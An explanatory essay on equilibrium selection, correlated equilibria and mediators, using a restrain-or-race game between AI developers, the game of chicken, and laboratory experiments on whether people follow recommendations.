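# Correlated equilibria, mediators and international institutions as equilibrium selection devices

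## Why some games need a device to choose between stable outcomes

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Many of these situations have more than one stable outcome. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and either custom lasts once everyone expects it. Equilibrium selection is whatever determines which stable outcome people end up in. A selection device is a signal, recommendation, text or event that does this by changing what people expect of each other, without changing how good or bad each outcome is for them. A traffic light on a road without police is a simple example. No one is rewarded for stopping or fined for going, and drivers stop at red largely because they expect the cross traffic to be moving.

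International politics is an obvious place to look for such devices, because there is no world government to punish states that break their agreements. A treaty, a court ruling or a summit may still change what governments expect of each other. An international body set up to restrain AI development could face the same limit, with expert staff and public attention but no power to fine or stop anyone. Its influence would depend heavily on which game the developers are playing.

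### One game with two stable outcomes

In this example, two AI developers, A and B, each choose between restraining (holding back development for safety) and racing (developing at full speed). They could be companies or states, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Each developer, or player, assigns every outcome a number called its payoff, with higher numbers being better. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

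| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so it should restrain. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing, so it should race. The same holds for B. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own action. This game has two "pure" Nash equilibria, meaning ones in which neither player randomizes. In one, both restrain, and in the other, both race. Game theorists call this game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch their prey only by acting together, and political scientists often call it an "assurance game".

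Both developers prefer 4 to 2, but they can get stuck at 2 because restraint is risky. Let p be the probability A assigns to B restraining. A then expects 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing, so restraint is at least as good only when p is at least 2/3. If A has no idea what B will do, and so sets p at one half, it expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, and it races. If B reasons the same way, each finds its pessimism confirmed, although neither wanted this result. A selection device for this game therefore needs to raise each side's confidence that the other will restrain above two-thirds.

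If the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the only racer captures the whole market, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing now gives A an average of 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint for every possible p. The only equilibrium is that both race, though both would prefer joint restraint. A recommendation to restrain fails because even a player who is certain the other will follow it gains 1 by racing.

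The change from one game to the other is gradual. If the payoff from racing alone is t, a player must be at least 2/(6 − t) confident that the other will show restraint for restraint to be worthwhile. That threshold is about 67% at t = 3, 80% at 3.5 and 100% at 4. Above 4, no amount of confidence is enough. These payoffs are chosen for easy arithmetic, and which game the real AI race resembles is an empirical question.

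Chicken, also called hawk-dove, differs from both. Two drivers speed toward each other, each wants to stand firm if the other swerves, and a collision is the worst result for both. There are again two pure equilibria, but in each one driver wins and the other yields, so whatever selects the equilibrium also picks the winner. In *Why Nations Cooperate*, the political scientist Arthur Stein (1990) gives a milder example of the same difficulty, in which two cars reach an intersection together. A rule that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens would prevent collisions, and so would a rule that the car on the right goes first. But the Cadillac rule makes the same drivers wait every time, while the other rule gives everyone a turn. A mediator can also spread the wins by drawing lots and telling each player only its own part, which is the idea behind Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

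### How expectations come to agree

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how people settle on one equilibrium without talking. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had arranged nothing in advance. Two people choosing at random would almost never meet, but over half of those he asked chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon, as the legal scholar Richard McAdams recounts in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000). Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an outcome that players expect each other to choose because it stands out.

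Which option stands out depends on who is choosing. In an interview (Steelman 2005, *Thomas Schelling*), Schelling explained that many of his respondents were students when most New England colleges were single-sex. Couples met in New York, and the trains all went to Grand Central, so the information desk there was the natural spot. Later students almost never gave that answer when he asked them the question.

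People rely on reasoning about each other as well as on familiarity. In an experiment that McAdams describes, researchers asked one group to name a flower, and 35% said "rose". They told another group that matching an unseen partner would earn them more, and 67% said "rose". Evidently, many people in the second group had thought of another flower but worked out what most others would say. However, they lost little by guessing wrong, and they had no safe option like racing in the stag hunt, which always yields at least 2.

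Third parties can also create focal points. Schelling's example was a department store sign suggesting that people who lose each other meet at the information booth. The store needs no authority over its customers for this to work, but the sign must be conspicuous and no rival sign can suggest a different place.

A signal also helps more when everyone can see that everyone else sees it. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a neutral body writes privately to A and B and recommends restraint. A has its letter but cannot tell whether B's arrived. Even if B's did arrive, B may doubt that A got one, and may race for that reason. Each doubt lowers p, possibly below two-thirds. A public signal, such as an announcement in front of both, removes these doubts together. Nobody really thinks through an infinite series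 of beliefs, and McAdams suggests that people need only the first belief or two, plus good reason to accept the rest if they ever thought about them.

The players could also use cheap talk, meaning messages that bind no one and don't change the payoffs. Two people trying to meet have no motive to lie about where they are going. In the stag hunt, a developer that intends to race gets 3 if the other restrains and only 2 if it does not, so it too wants the other to believe that both will restrain. Honest and deceptive developers would therefore both promise restraint. But a developer that expects its promise to be believed does best by keeping it, since joint restraint gives it 4 rather than 3. So cheap talk can work here, but only among players who already partly trust it. In the prisoner's dilemma, being believed only makes it more profitable to break the promise.

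### What an institution can change

An institution can affect players' payoffs, information or expectations. These effects are distinct, although a real institution may have more than one at once.

Enforcement changes payoffs by having an outside body punish or reward the players. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a fine of 2.5 on racing makes restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. A fine of 1.5 is too small for that, but it lowers the payoff to 3.5 for racing alone and 0.5 for joint racing, which turns the dilemma into a stag hunt with a threshold of one half. Weak enforcement can therefore create a game with two stable outcomes, and the players may still need a selection device to choose between them.

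Information concerns facts, such as what the other side has done or what it wants. Suppose A knows its own payoffs but thinks there is a 40% chance that B would get 5 from racing alone. That kind of B always races, so A's p cannot exceed 60%, and no public appeal will make restraint worthwhile for A. Evidence that cuts the 40% to 20% makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because A must still expect the other kind of B to restrain at least five times in six. Such evidence comes from a verifier, a third party that observes and reports whether players are doing what they said.

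A device that works only by changing expectations, such as the department store sign, supplies no new facts about what anyone does or wants. In McAdams's account of law, the right expectations are enough to solve coordination problems, but problems like the prisoner's dilemma require a change in payoffs.

Reciprocity, the players' own responses to each other's violations, can partly replace enforcement by an outside body. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player who races alone gets 5. Now there is an even chance of another round after each one, and a reciprocator restrains until the other side races, then races for good. Two reciprocators each average 8 in total. A player who always races averages 7 against a reciprocator, getting 5 once and then 2 in any later round, so cheating no longer brings an advantage. But two players who always race average 4 each, and a reciprocator who meets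 one averages only 2. These four payoffs form a stag hunt, again with a threshold of exactly two-thirds.

In *Theories and Empirical Studies of International Institutions*, Martin and Simmons (1998) point out that repeating a prisoner's dilemma can create a great many equilibria, which turns a problem of temptation into one of coordination. They conclude that outside monitoring cannot produce stable cooperation by itself, because the players must also settle on which pattern of cooperation to follow. Reciprocity also requires that players notice violations and have later chances to respond. Stein doubted that international politics often meets these conditions, since states can disappear and the stakes may be too high to risk a single betrayal. That worry applies with some force to a technology race that one side might hope to win for good.

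Information and reciprocity also support each other. A political scientist writing on the blog Duck of Minerva compares international institutions to alarm bells and argues that an angry letter deters no one by itself, but may make other states more likely to punish the offender, which will deter some would-be offenders. In the underlying model, the punishing state always heeds the alarm. When a reader questioned this, the author agreed that it was unrealistic and that ignored alarms would weaken the effect but not remove it.

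### The dispute over institutions without power

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the competition of states for power and security, expect little from institutions that cannot coerce. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argues that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have minimal influence on what states do. He accepts that states frequently cooperate, but argues that no state can be sure of another's intentions, which may change quickly, and that each must look after its own survival.

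Realists add that states care about relative gains, meaning who comes out ahead. Suppose the payoffs in the running game (4, 3, 2 and 0) measure only what each developer gains for itself, and that each also values its lead over the other. If a point of lead is worth more than a third of a point of its own gain, each developer prefers racing alone to joint restraint, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is then the only equilibrium, so a selection device has nothing to choose between. Political scientists disagree about how often concerns about relative gains are this strong. *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin 1995), a reply to Mearsheimer, cites work by Duncan Snidal which found that relative gains are unlikely to impede cooperation much when the absolute gains are large or when more than two states are involved. They might impede it more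 in a race with two clear leaders and a decisive prize.

Institutionalists start from much the same picture of self-interested states. As Oye (1985) puts it in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, states can realize common interests even though no sovereign enforces agreements between them. Institutionalists add that the difficulty of cooperating varies with the game. In *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982), Stein separated two kinds of problem. Coordination means converging on one of several equilibria, and it is self-enforcing because a player that departs from the arrangement hurts itself. For example, pilots and air traffic controllers who share no other language speak English, and none of them gains by defecting. Collaboration means holding to an outcome that each side is tempted to abandon, as in arms control, and it requires explicit definitions of cheating and ways to detect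 it.

Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, also thought it was a mistake to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. Martin (1992), in *Interests, Power, and Multilateralism*, concluded that multilateral bodies may be a feasible and efficient answer to coordination problems, but not to collaboration problems.

The distinction does not settle the argument in the institutionalists' favor. Fearon (1998) writes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that early theorists of cooperation themselves implied that situations like the prisoner's dilemma are the more common and more fundamental ones in world politics. And if coordination enforces itself, it is unclear why anyone needs an institution for it. Stein thought that an assurance game requires no institution as long as each side knows the other's preferences. His example was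 extradition treaties, which he said give nervous governments assurance "and nothing more". This conclusion seems too hasty. In the restrain/race game, both sides can know all the payoffs and still race because each doubts that the other will take the risk of restraint, so assurance may be all that is missing.

Institutions can also help when many states are involved or when states disagree over which equilibrium is best. They can supply what Keohane and Martin call "constructed focal points", making one cooperative outcome prominent among several. The standard example is the European Court of Justice. The European Community had several ways to complete its internal market, and the court made mutual recognition focal. Under mutual recognition, member states accept each other's product rules. According to Martin and Simmons, the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast proposed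 this interpretation, and critics attacked it for paying too little attention to who gained more under each option. The example also doesn't cleanly test a body without enforcement, because the court's rulings bind member states and national courts apply them.

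## A mediator in the game of chicken: Aumann's correlated equilibrium

In the stag hunt, both developers want the same outcome, so a mediator only has to make each confident that the other will cooperate. In chicken, each wants the other to give way. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in the 1970s that even a mediator with no power can do more in chicken than pick the winner, provided it tells each player only part of what it knows.

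*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) uses a version of chicken with convenient numbers. Each player can yield or stand firm, and A's payoff is again listed first.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A yields** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **A stands firm** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one player stands firm and gets 9 while the other yields and gets 3. In the mixed equilibrium, both choose at random. Suppose B stands firm with probability q. Standing firm then gives A an average of 9(1 − q), and yielding gives 7(1 − q) + 3q. These are equal when q is 2/5, so if both players stand firm two-fifths of the time, neither can gain by changing strategy. Each gets 5.4 on average. This equilibrium favors neither player, but they collide 16% of the time.

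A coin toss that both players see works better. If A stands firm on heads and B on tails, while the other yields, they never collide, and each expects a payoff of (9 + 3)/2 = 6. The loser of the toss has a reason to yield, since standing firm too would bring 0 instead of 3.

Aumann's device adds the outcome in which both yield. Suppose a mediator draws one of three cards with equal probability. On the first card A stands firm and B yields, on the second B stands firm and A yields, and on the third both yield. The players know these odds, but the mediator tells each player only its own part. If A hears "stand firm", the mediator must have drawn the first card, so B is yielding, and A gets 9 by standing firm and only 7 by yielding. If A hears "yield", the second and third cards are equally likely. Yielding then gives A an average of (3 + 7)/2 = 5, and standing firm gives (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5. So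 A does best to obey in both cases, and by symmetry so does B. Each expects (9 + 3 + 7)/3, or 6 1/3, more than the coin toss gave them.

### The obedience inequalities

A correlated equilibrium is a known probability distribution over joint actions such that each player, told only their own part, wants to follow it if the others do. Take any one player. Write p(a, b) for the probability that the mediator picks action a for this player and actions b for the others, and u(a, b) for this player's payoff from that outcome. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player, every recommendation a and every alternative action a′,

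Σ p(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. If we divide the left side by the total probability of hearing a, it becomes the average gain from obeying instead of switching to a′, given what the recommendation reveals about the other players.

For chicken this gives four conditions. Let f be the probability that the mediator tells only A to stand firm, g the probability that it tells only B to stand firm, y the probability that it tells both to yield, and c the probability that it tells both to stand firm. When A hears "stand firm", obeying gains 2 if B yields (9 instead of 7) and loses 3 if B stands firm (0 instead of 3), so A obeys if 2f ≥ 3c. When A hears "yield", obeying gains 3 if B stands firm and loses 2 if B yields, so A obeys if 3g ≥ 2y. The conditions for B are 2g ≥ 3c and 3f ≥ 2y. If the mediator treats the players alike, f equals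 g and the conditions reduce to 2f ≥ 3c and 3f ≥ 2y.

| Device | f = g | y | c | "Stand firm": 2f ≥ 3c | "Yield": 3f ≥ 2y | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed equilibrium | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 ≥ 0.48 | 0.72 ≥ 0.72 | 5.4 |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 ≥ 0 | 3/2 ≥ 0 | 6 |
| Three cards | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 ≥ 0 | 1 ≥ 2/3 | 6 1/3 |
| Best symmetric | 2/7 | 3/7 | 0 | 4/7 ≥ 0 | 6/7 ≥ 6/7 | 6 3/7 |
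| Worst symmetric | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 ≥ 3/4 | 9/8 ≥ 0 | 4.5 |
| Too generous | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 ≥ 0 | fails: 0.3 < 1.6 | 6.8 if both obeyed |

The best symmetric device has c = 0, since collisions only lower the average payoff. Then y = 1 − 2f, and each player's average is 12f + 7y, or 7 − 2f, so the mediator wants f to be as small as possible. But a player told to yield will obey only if 3f ≥ 2(1 − 2f), which requires f to be at least 2/7. At f = 2/7, the average is 6 3/7. A smaller f fails, as the last row shows. There, a player told to yield knows the other has been told the same with probability 8/9, so standing firm is worth 8 and yielding only about 6.6.

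A mediator can also do harm, even when everyone has good reason to obey it. In the worst symmetric equilibrium, the mediator never tells both players to yield, and a quarter of the time it tells both to stand firm, so they collide. A player told to stand firm faces a 2/5 chance of a collision and is indifferent between obeying and yielding. A player told to yield knows that the other has been told to stand firm, and so expects to get 3 by yielding and 0 by standing firm. Both obey if each expects the other to, and their average payoff is 4.5, less than the 5.4 they could get by randomizing on their own.

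Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which players learn nothing about the others' recommendations from their own. Correlated equilibria are easier to calculate, however, because their conditions are all linear in the probabilities. Finding the best one for a given purpose is a routine linear programming problem.

### Why the mediator has to keep secrets

Both players can average more than 6 only if their signals are private. When a signal is public, both players know it before they choose, so their strategies after each signal must form a Nash equilibrium, or one of them would want to deviate. A public signal can therefore only average Nash equilibria. The joint payoffs of the Nash equilibria in this game are 12, 12 and 10.8, so the total cannot average more than 12 with a public signal. The three cards reach 12 2/3, and the best symmetric device reaches 12 6/7.

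Suppose the mediator's draw leaks to A. Whenever the card has both players yielding, A knows that B will yield, so A stands firm and takes 9. If B learns of the leak, B can no longer treat "yield" as a sign that A may be yielding too, and the arrangement no longer works. The stag hunt doesn't have this problem, because joint restraint is already a Nash equilibrium and gives both players their highest payoff, so a mediator there should speak as publicly as possible.

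When players learn things can matter in the same way. Forges and Ray (2024), in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, give an example from the economist Roger Myerson. The first player can stay out, which gives both players 3, or go in, after which the two play a game with two pure equilibria. Each equilibrium gives one player 7 and the other 2, and both get nothing if they fail to coordinate. If a public coin toss after entry picks the equilibrium, each player gets 4.5 on average, so going in is worthwhile. But if the first player sees the toss before deciding, it stays out whenever it would get 2. No device that gives all its advice before the game starts can bring the second player more than 3.

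In some games, a mediator adds nothing. Forges and Ray mention two-player games of pure conflict, where correlation can't raise both players' payoffs. They also cite the economist Luchang Liu, who showed in 1996 that in a standard model of competition, where firms with constant costs decide how much to produce, the only correlated equilibrium is the single Nash equilibrium.

### From signals to recommendations

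In Aumann's first formulation, *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974), players observe outside events and choose accordingly, without a mediator to instruct them. According to Forges and Ray, Aumann was mainly interested in events whose probabilities people dispute, such as horse races and elections, and Robert Rosenthal first used the term "correlated equilibrium" that same year. Applied to chicken, Aumann's construction has three equally likely states, X, Y and Z. A learns only whether the state is X, and B learns only whether it is Z. If A stands firm on X and B on Z, and each otherwise yields, the result is the same as with the three cards.

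Plain recommendations can replace any other kind of signal. If A receives weather reports and yields after both "rain" and "snow", a mediator can replace both reports with "yield". A then knows less, but since yielding was best after rain and after snow, it is still best when A can't tell which occurred. The same step works for every action and every player. So a mediator who privately recommends actions can produce any joint behavior that a system of signals can produce in equilibrium. Forges and Ray call this the canonical representation of correlated equilibrium. It means that the obedience inequalities cover every possible signal, at least when the players move once and at the same time. The problem is harder when players have private information, because the mediator must first persuade them to report it honestly (see "Peace mediators who can only recommend").

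### Does rationality alone lead to correlated equilibrium?

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) thought that the usual case for Nash equilibrium was close to circular, since players follow their parts only because they expect the others to do the same. He proposed treating other people's choices like any other uncertain fact, to which a rational person assigns probabilities.

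Aumann's model starts from a list of possible states of the world, each of which fully describes the situation, including what every player does. Each player has information that rules out some states, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given that information. Aumann also assumed a common prior, meaning that players would all assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. From these assumptions he proved that the players' joint actions must follow a correlated equilibrium.

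The proof treats the state of the world as the mediator's draw and each player's choice as the mediator's recommendation to that player. The choice was best given everything the player knew, so it is also best on average over all the states in which the player makes it, which is the obedience condition. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium can arise in this way from some pattern of information.

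In this account, each player makes a definite choice without having to toss a coin, and the probabilities describe what the others don't know about it. Choices can also be correlated without the players conspiring. In Aumann's example, a player who knows that two others went to the same business school, but not what it teaches, will expect them to act alike without being able to guess how. Later writers applied the idea to institutions. As Hédoin (2016) recounts in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, the economist Herbert Gintis compared a social norm to a choreographer who observes a random event and then gives each person a directive.

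Even if we accept every assumption, the theorem does not determine which correlated equilibrium to expect. In the stag hunt, joint restraint and joint racing are both correlated equilibria, and so is any lottery between them.

Aumann's result depends mainly on the common prior. He gave an example of a zero-sum game in which rational play should give the first player 1 and the second −1. Without a common prior, both players can expect to win 3 if each is optimistic enough about how their choices will match up, and both are maximizing given their beliefs. In *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) showed that common knowledge of rationality without a common prior implies only a much weaker condition, correlated rationalizability. This condition excludes nothing in chicken, because each player does best to stand firm if they expect the other to yield, and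 to yield otherwise.

Aumann defended common priors by comparing probabilities with tastes. People ask experts about probabilities but not about what their own tastes should be, and they criticize each other for wishful thinking. In his view, people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing.

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, the economist Faruk Gul (1998) objected to the model under two interpretations. On the first, the states are just a notation for what the players believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. The players then never held a prior at an earlier stage, so the assumption that they shared one has no clear meaning. On the second, the earlier stage really happened, and the players must once have held beliefs about their own future actions. Gul considered both these beliefs and the common prior problematic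 and at odds with the Bayesian approach that Aumann wanted to vindicate.

Aumann replied in the same issue of *Econometrica* and maintained that people's probabilities should differ only when their information differs. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), who had seen an earlier version of Gul's argument, gave a more constructive answer in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*. They tried to explain what a common prior means for people who have beliefs now but no shared past.

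They use an example of Gul's. One person knows whether it is raining. The other thinks the chance of rain is either 40% or 50%, and the first considers these two estimates equally likely whatever the weather. All of this is common knowledge. No common prior fits these beliefs. If the second person's estimate has nothing to do with the weather, as the first believes, then the chance of rain should be the same whichever estimate the second person holds, and it can't be both 40% and 50%. Bonanno and Nehring found a quantity that the first person expects to be 0.11 and the second expects to be 0.12, and each knows that the other disagrees. They showed that, for two people, having no open disagreement of this kind amounts to a weak form of the common prior. Aumann's theorem requires a stronger form, in which the players also hold no false beliefs and all take this for granted.

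That gives the assumption a meaning but also shows how demanding it is, since rival developers or governments who openly disagree about who is ahead do not satisfy it. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, supported Aumann's conclusion with a different argument, which extended to whole groups of players the principle that rational people should not let anyone make a riskless profit at their expense (arbitrage). Hédoin still thought that Aumann's defense was purely formal and preferred to explain common priors by people reasoning in similar ways.

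This dispute matters less for institutions. Gul criticized the claim that rationality alone leads to correlated equilibrium. A mediator who publicly announces the odds and then draws from them gives the players a common prior about the recommendations, as Duffy and Feltovich point out. This requires only that the players believe the announcement.

### Why no signal rescues the prisoner's dilemma

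An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives the player more whatever the others do. No mediator can get a rational player to take such an action. Let a be the dominated action and a′ the better one. Then every term in square brackets in the obedience inequality, u(a, b) − u(a′, b), is negative. The probabilities can't be negative, so the sum can reach zero only if every p(a, b) is zero. A correlated equilibrium therefore never includes a recommendation to play a.

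In the running game with a payoff of 5 for racing alone, racing strictly dominates restraint. Let r be the probability that the mediator recommends restraint to both developers, and s the probability that it recommends restraint to A and racing to B. When A hears "restrain", obeying costs it 1 if B restrains (4 instead of 5) and 2 if B races (0 instead of 2). The condition is

−1 × r − 2 × s ≥ 0,

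which forces r and s to be zero. The same argument applies to B, and the only distribution left is the one in which both race for certain. Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev (2017), in *Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell*, get the same result when they classify the symmetric correlated equilibria of symmetric two-by-two games. Because recommendations can stand in for any system of signals, the result also covers one-off private briefings, public appeals and announcements of every kind, as long as they leave the payoffs and the available actions as they were.

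If racing alone pays only 3, the condition becomes r − 2s ≥ 0, which is the stag hunt's two-thirds threshold in another form.

A mediator can achieve more in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, a player does better to stand firm if the opponent will yield and to yield if the opponent will stand firm, so a mediator can exploit the player's uncertainty about what the opponent will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better to defect whatever the opponent does, so uncertainty cannot induce cooperation.

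### Someone still has to listen

In a correlated equilibrium, each player wants to follow the mediator's recommendation *if the others follow theirs*. If B throws the mediator's letters away unread, A's recommendation carries no information about what B will do, so A has no reason to read it either. Duffy and Feltovich note that it is always an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the mediator. Game theorists call this a "babbling" equilibrium, and there is one for each Nash equilibrium of the original game, in which the players act as they would have without the recommendations. Chicken has three Nash equilibria, so adding a mediator gives it three babbling equilibria.

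In the stag hunt, even if a neutral body publicly recommends restraint, both developers will race if each expects the other to ignore the recommendation. Both would be better off following it, but ignoring it and racing is also an equilibrium of the larger game that includes the mediator.

A mediator can therefore select an equilibrium only if players have some reason to follow that mediator rather than another. People might have followed it before, it might have a legal mandate, or it might be the only conspicuous candidate, like the single sign in Schelling's department store. If two mediators make different recommendations, the players face the original problem again. The theory cannot establish how often people obey, but experimenters have measured this directly (see "Laboratory tests of whether people follow recommendations").

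### Mediators that act for the players

So far every player has heard a recommendation and then decided what to do. Players can get further if they give up some of that freedom in advance. The weakest form of this is the coarse correlated equilibrium, which Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed in 1978. Each player decides whether to commit to the mediator's device *before* hearing what it recommends. Those who commit must then carry out their part, and those who decline choose an action for themselves. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if each player prefers to commit when the others do. In symbols, for every player and every action a′ it might choose instead,

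Σ p(a, b) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(a, b) × u(a′, b),

where both sums now run over all joint actions, including the player's own.

Forges and Ray describe a game in which each player has three actions and the only correlated equilibrium gives both players 3. If a mediator picked one of three joint actions with equal probability, each player would get 4 on average. The first player would get 3, 7 or 2, depending on the draw. If it could still change its mind after the draw, it would refuse to take the action that brings 2, since another of its actions would bring 4. But it has to decide whether to commit before the draw, and the best it can expect by declining is 8/3, so it commits. The action that brings 2 is strictly dominated, so commitment can get players to take dominated actions, which recommendations alone never do.

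Unfortunately this doesn't help in the running game, because coarse correlated equilibria and ordinary correlated equilibria are the same when each player has only two actions. A player who declines the device in order to race changes its action only in the cases where the device would have had it restrain, so it faces the same comparison as a player who hears "restrain". In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if B has committed to a device that always has both sides restrain, A can decline, race against a restrained opponent and get 5.

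Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium*, studied a mediator that closes this loophole. Each player can either act alone or let the mediator act for them by a rule it has announced beforehand. The rule can depend on which players delegate. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) formalizes this by giving each player an extra yes-or-no choice, whether to delegate. The mediator sees all the choices and then picks the actions of those who said yes.

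In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can announce that it will choose restraint for both developers if both delegate, but will race on behalf of the one who delegates if only one does. If racing alone is worth 5, the payoffs are:

| | B delegates | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A delegates** | 4, 4 | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **A restrains** | 0, 5 | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 2, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

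If B delegates, A gets 4 by delegating, 2 by racing and 0 by restraining on its own. Delegating and racing both give A 5 if B restrains independently and 2 if B races. So delegating is never worse for A than racing, and it is better when B delegates. Joint restraint, which no recommendation could produce, is now an equilibrium. It is also stable if the two developers can coordinate, because no joint change of plan gives both more than 4. This kind of stability was Monderer and Tennenholtz's main concern.

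This mediator is more powerful because it makes restraint conditional. If A declines, B is released from restraint, so A cannot get the 5. Under a coarse correlated equilibrium, B would remain committed and A could exploit that. Delegation is also safe, unlike restraint in the stag hunt, where a developer had to be two-thirds confident of its partner. Here, any chance that the other side will delegate makes delegating better than racing, and a developer loses nothing by delegating if the other side does not. Even so, players may still fail to use the device. If B is certain to race, A gets 2 whether it delegates or races, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium, although a fragile one.

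Mediators with different rules can also compete. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents built on large language models into social dilemmas, makes the choice of mediator part of the game. Each agent designs a mediator that specifies what to play for each possible number of delegating players. The agents then hold an approval vote, and the proposal with the most approvals becomes the mediator, with ties broken at random.

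A further difficulty in larger groups is that the mediator keeps players in by acting differently when somebody stays out, which can hurt those who did delegate. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* illustrates this with people booking tables at restaurants with limited space. A "punishing" mediator sends everyone who delegated to the same restaurant as the one person who did not, so that person will probably get no table, but neither will most of the others. Similarly, if a mediator for ten AI developers restrains only when all ten delegate, a single holdout would restart the race for everyone. The mediator would also need control over whether each participant restrains or races, which is far more than companies or governments give up when they agree to listen to advice.

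## Laboratory tests of whether people follow recommendations

Economists have tested correlated equilibrium by paying students small sums to play chicken and similar games. Typically, the experimenter announces the odds of the possible recommendations, a computer draws one for each player, and the players decide whether to follow them. Players usually follow recommendations more often than they would by chance, but far from always.

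### Good and bad advice

Duffy and Feltovich recruited 192 subjects, mostly University of Pittsburgh undergraduates, to play the version of chicken described above, in which payoffs run from 0 to 9. Each subject played 40 rounds against changing opponents, 20 with recommendations and 20 without. The experimenters never urged anyone to follow the recommendations, and they used a quiz to check that subjects knew they didn't have to.

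Each subject saw one of four kinds of recommendation. "Good" recommendations came from the three-card device and "Nash" recommendations from the coin toss. Under "bad" recommendations, exactly one player was advised to stand firm in 80% of rounds and both were in the rest. This is an equilibrium, but it gives each player a payoff of only 4.8. "Very good" recommendations came from the device whose payoffs were too high for an equilibrium, under which both players are advised to yield 80% of the time.

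Even subjects who ignore their recommendations will match some of them by chance. In the mixed equilibrium, players yield 60% of the time, so they match 60% of recommendations to yield and 40% of recommendations to stand firm. Each chance rate below is the average of these two figures, weighted by how often subjects heard each recommendation.

| Recommendations | Followed | Chance rate | Followed in last five rounds | Average payoff | Payoff if all obeyed |
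| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 73% | 53% | 76% | 5.44 | 6.33 |
| Nash | 67% | 50% | 70% | 5.65 | 6.00 |
| Bad | 54% | 48% | 53% | 5.18 | 4.80 |
| Very good | 60% | 58% | 51% | 5.35 | 6.80 |

Over all 20 rounds, only the good and Nash rates were significantly above chance. The threshold for significance was lenient because, with four sessions of each kind, the test could not give a p-value below 1 in 16.

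Subjects learned to ignore the "very good" recommendations. This matters because subjects might have followed other recommendations just to please the experimenters, or because they liked the sound of a high joint payoff. Either motive should have led them to follow the "very good" recommendations at least as often.

The "bad" result is harder to interpret. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that it is difficult to lead people into an equilibrium worse than what they could reach alone. But subjects who heard "stand firm" had little reason to obey. Even if everyone else obeyed, standing firm would earn them 6 on average and yielding would earn them 5 2/3. Another explanation, suggested by a referee, is that the bad and very good devices require harder arithmetic. Subjects have to work with chances like 1/3 or 8/9, whereas the other two devices involve only certainties and even odds.

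Recommendations changed behavior more than earnings. Subjects averaged 5.39 without recommendations, and average payoffs did not differ significantly among the four kinds of recommendation. One reason is that a pair reliably reaches the intended outcome only if both players obey, and under good recommendations both did so only 53% of the time. Individual players still gained by obeying. When good recommendations told a player to stand firm, the opponent yielded about 73% of the time, and standing firm has the higher expected payoff whenever the opponent yields more than 60% of the time.

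### Why people disobey

People might disobey a sensible recommendation because they make mistakes, doubt that the other player will obey, or care about what the other player gets. Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tried to separate these explanations. They used a similar game and a device that would have paid each player roughly 50% more than the mixed equilibrium if both obeyed. Subjects facing other people obeyed about 80% of the time and earned less than they would have with full obedience.

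Cason and Sharma then had subjects play against robots, computer programs that always followed their recommendations, and the subjects' play matched the correlated equilibrium. Playing against a robot removes doubt about what the other player will do, but it also removes any wish to be kind, fair or spiteful to another person. So in a control treatment, human subjects received the robots' earnings. This restored any reason to disobey out of concern for another person's earnings, but subjects still followed their recommendations. Cason and Sharma conclude that doubt about others, not social preferences, had caused the disobedience. Duffy and Feltovich interpret the study a little differently, as evidence that mistakes, doubt and social preferences all had some effect.

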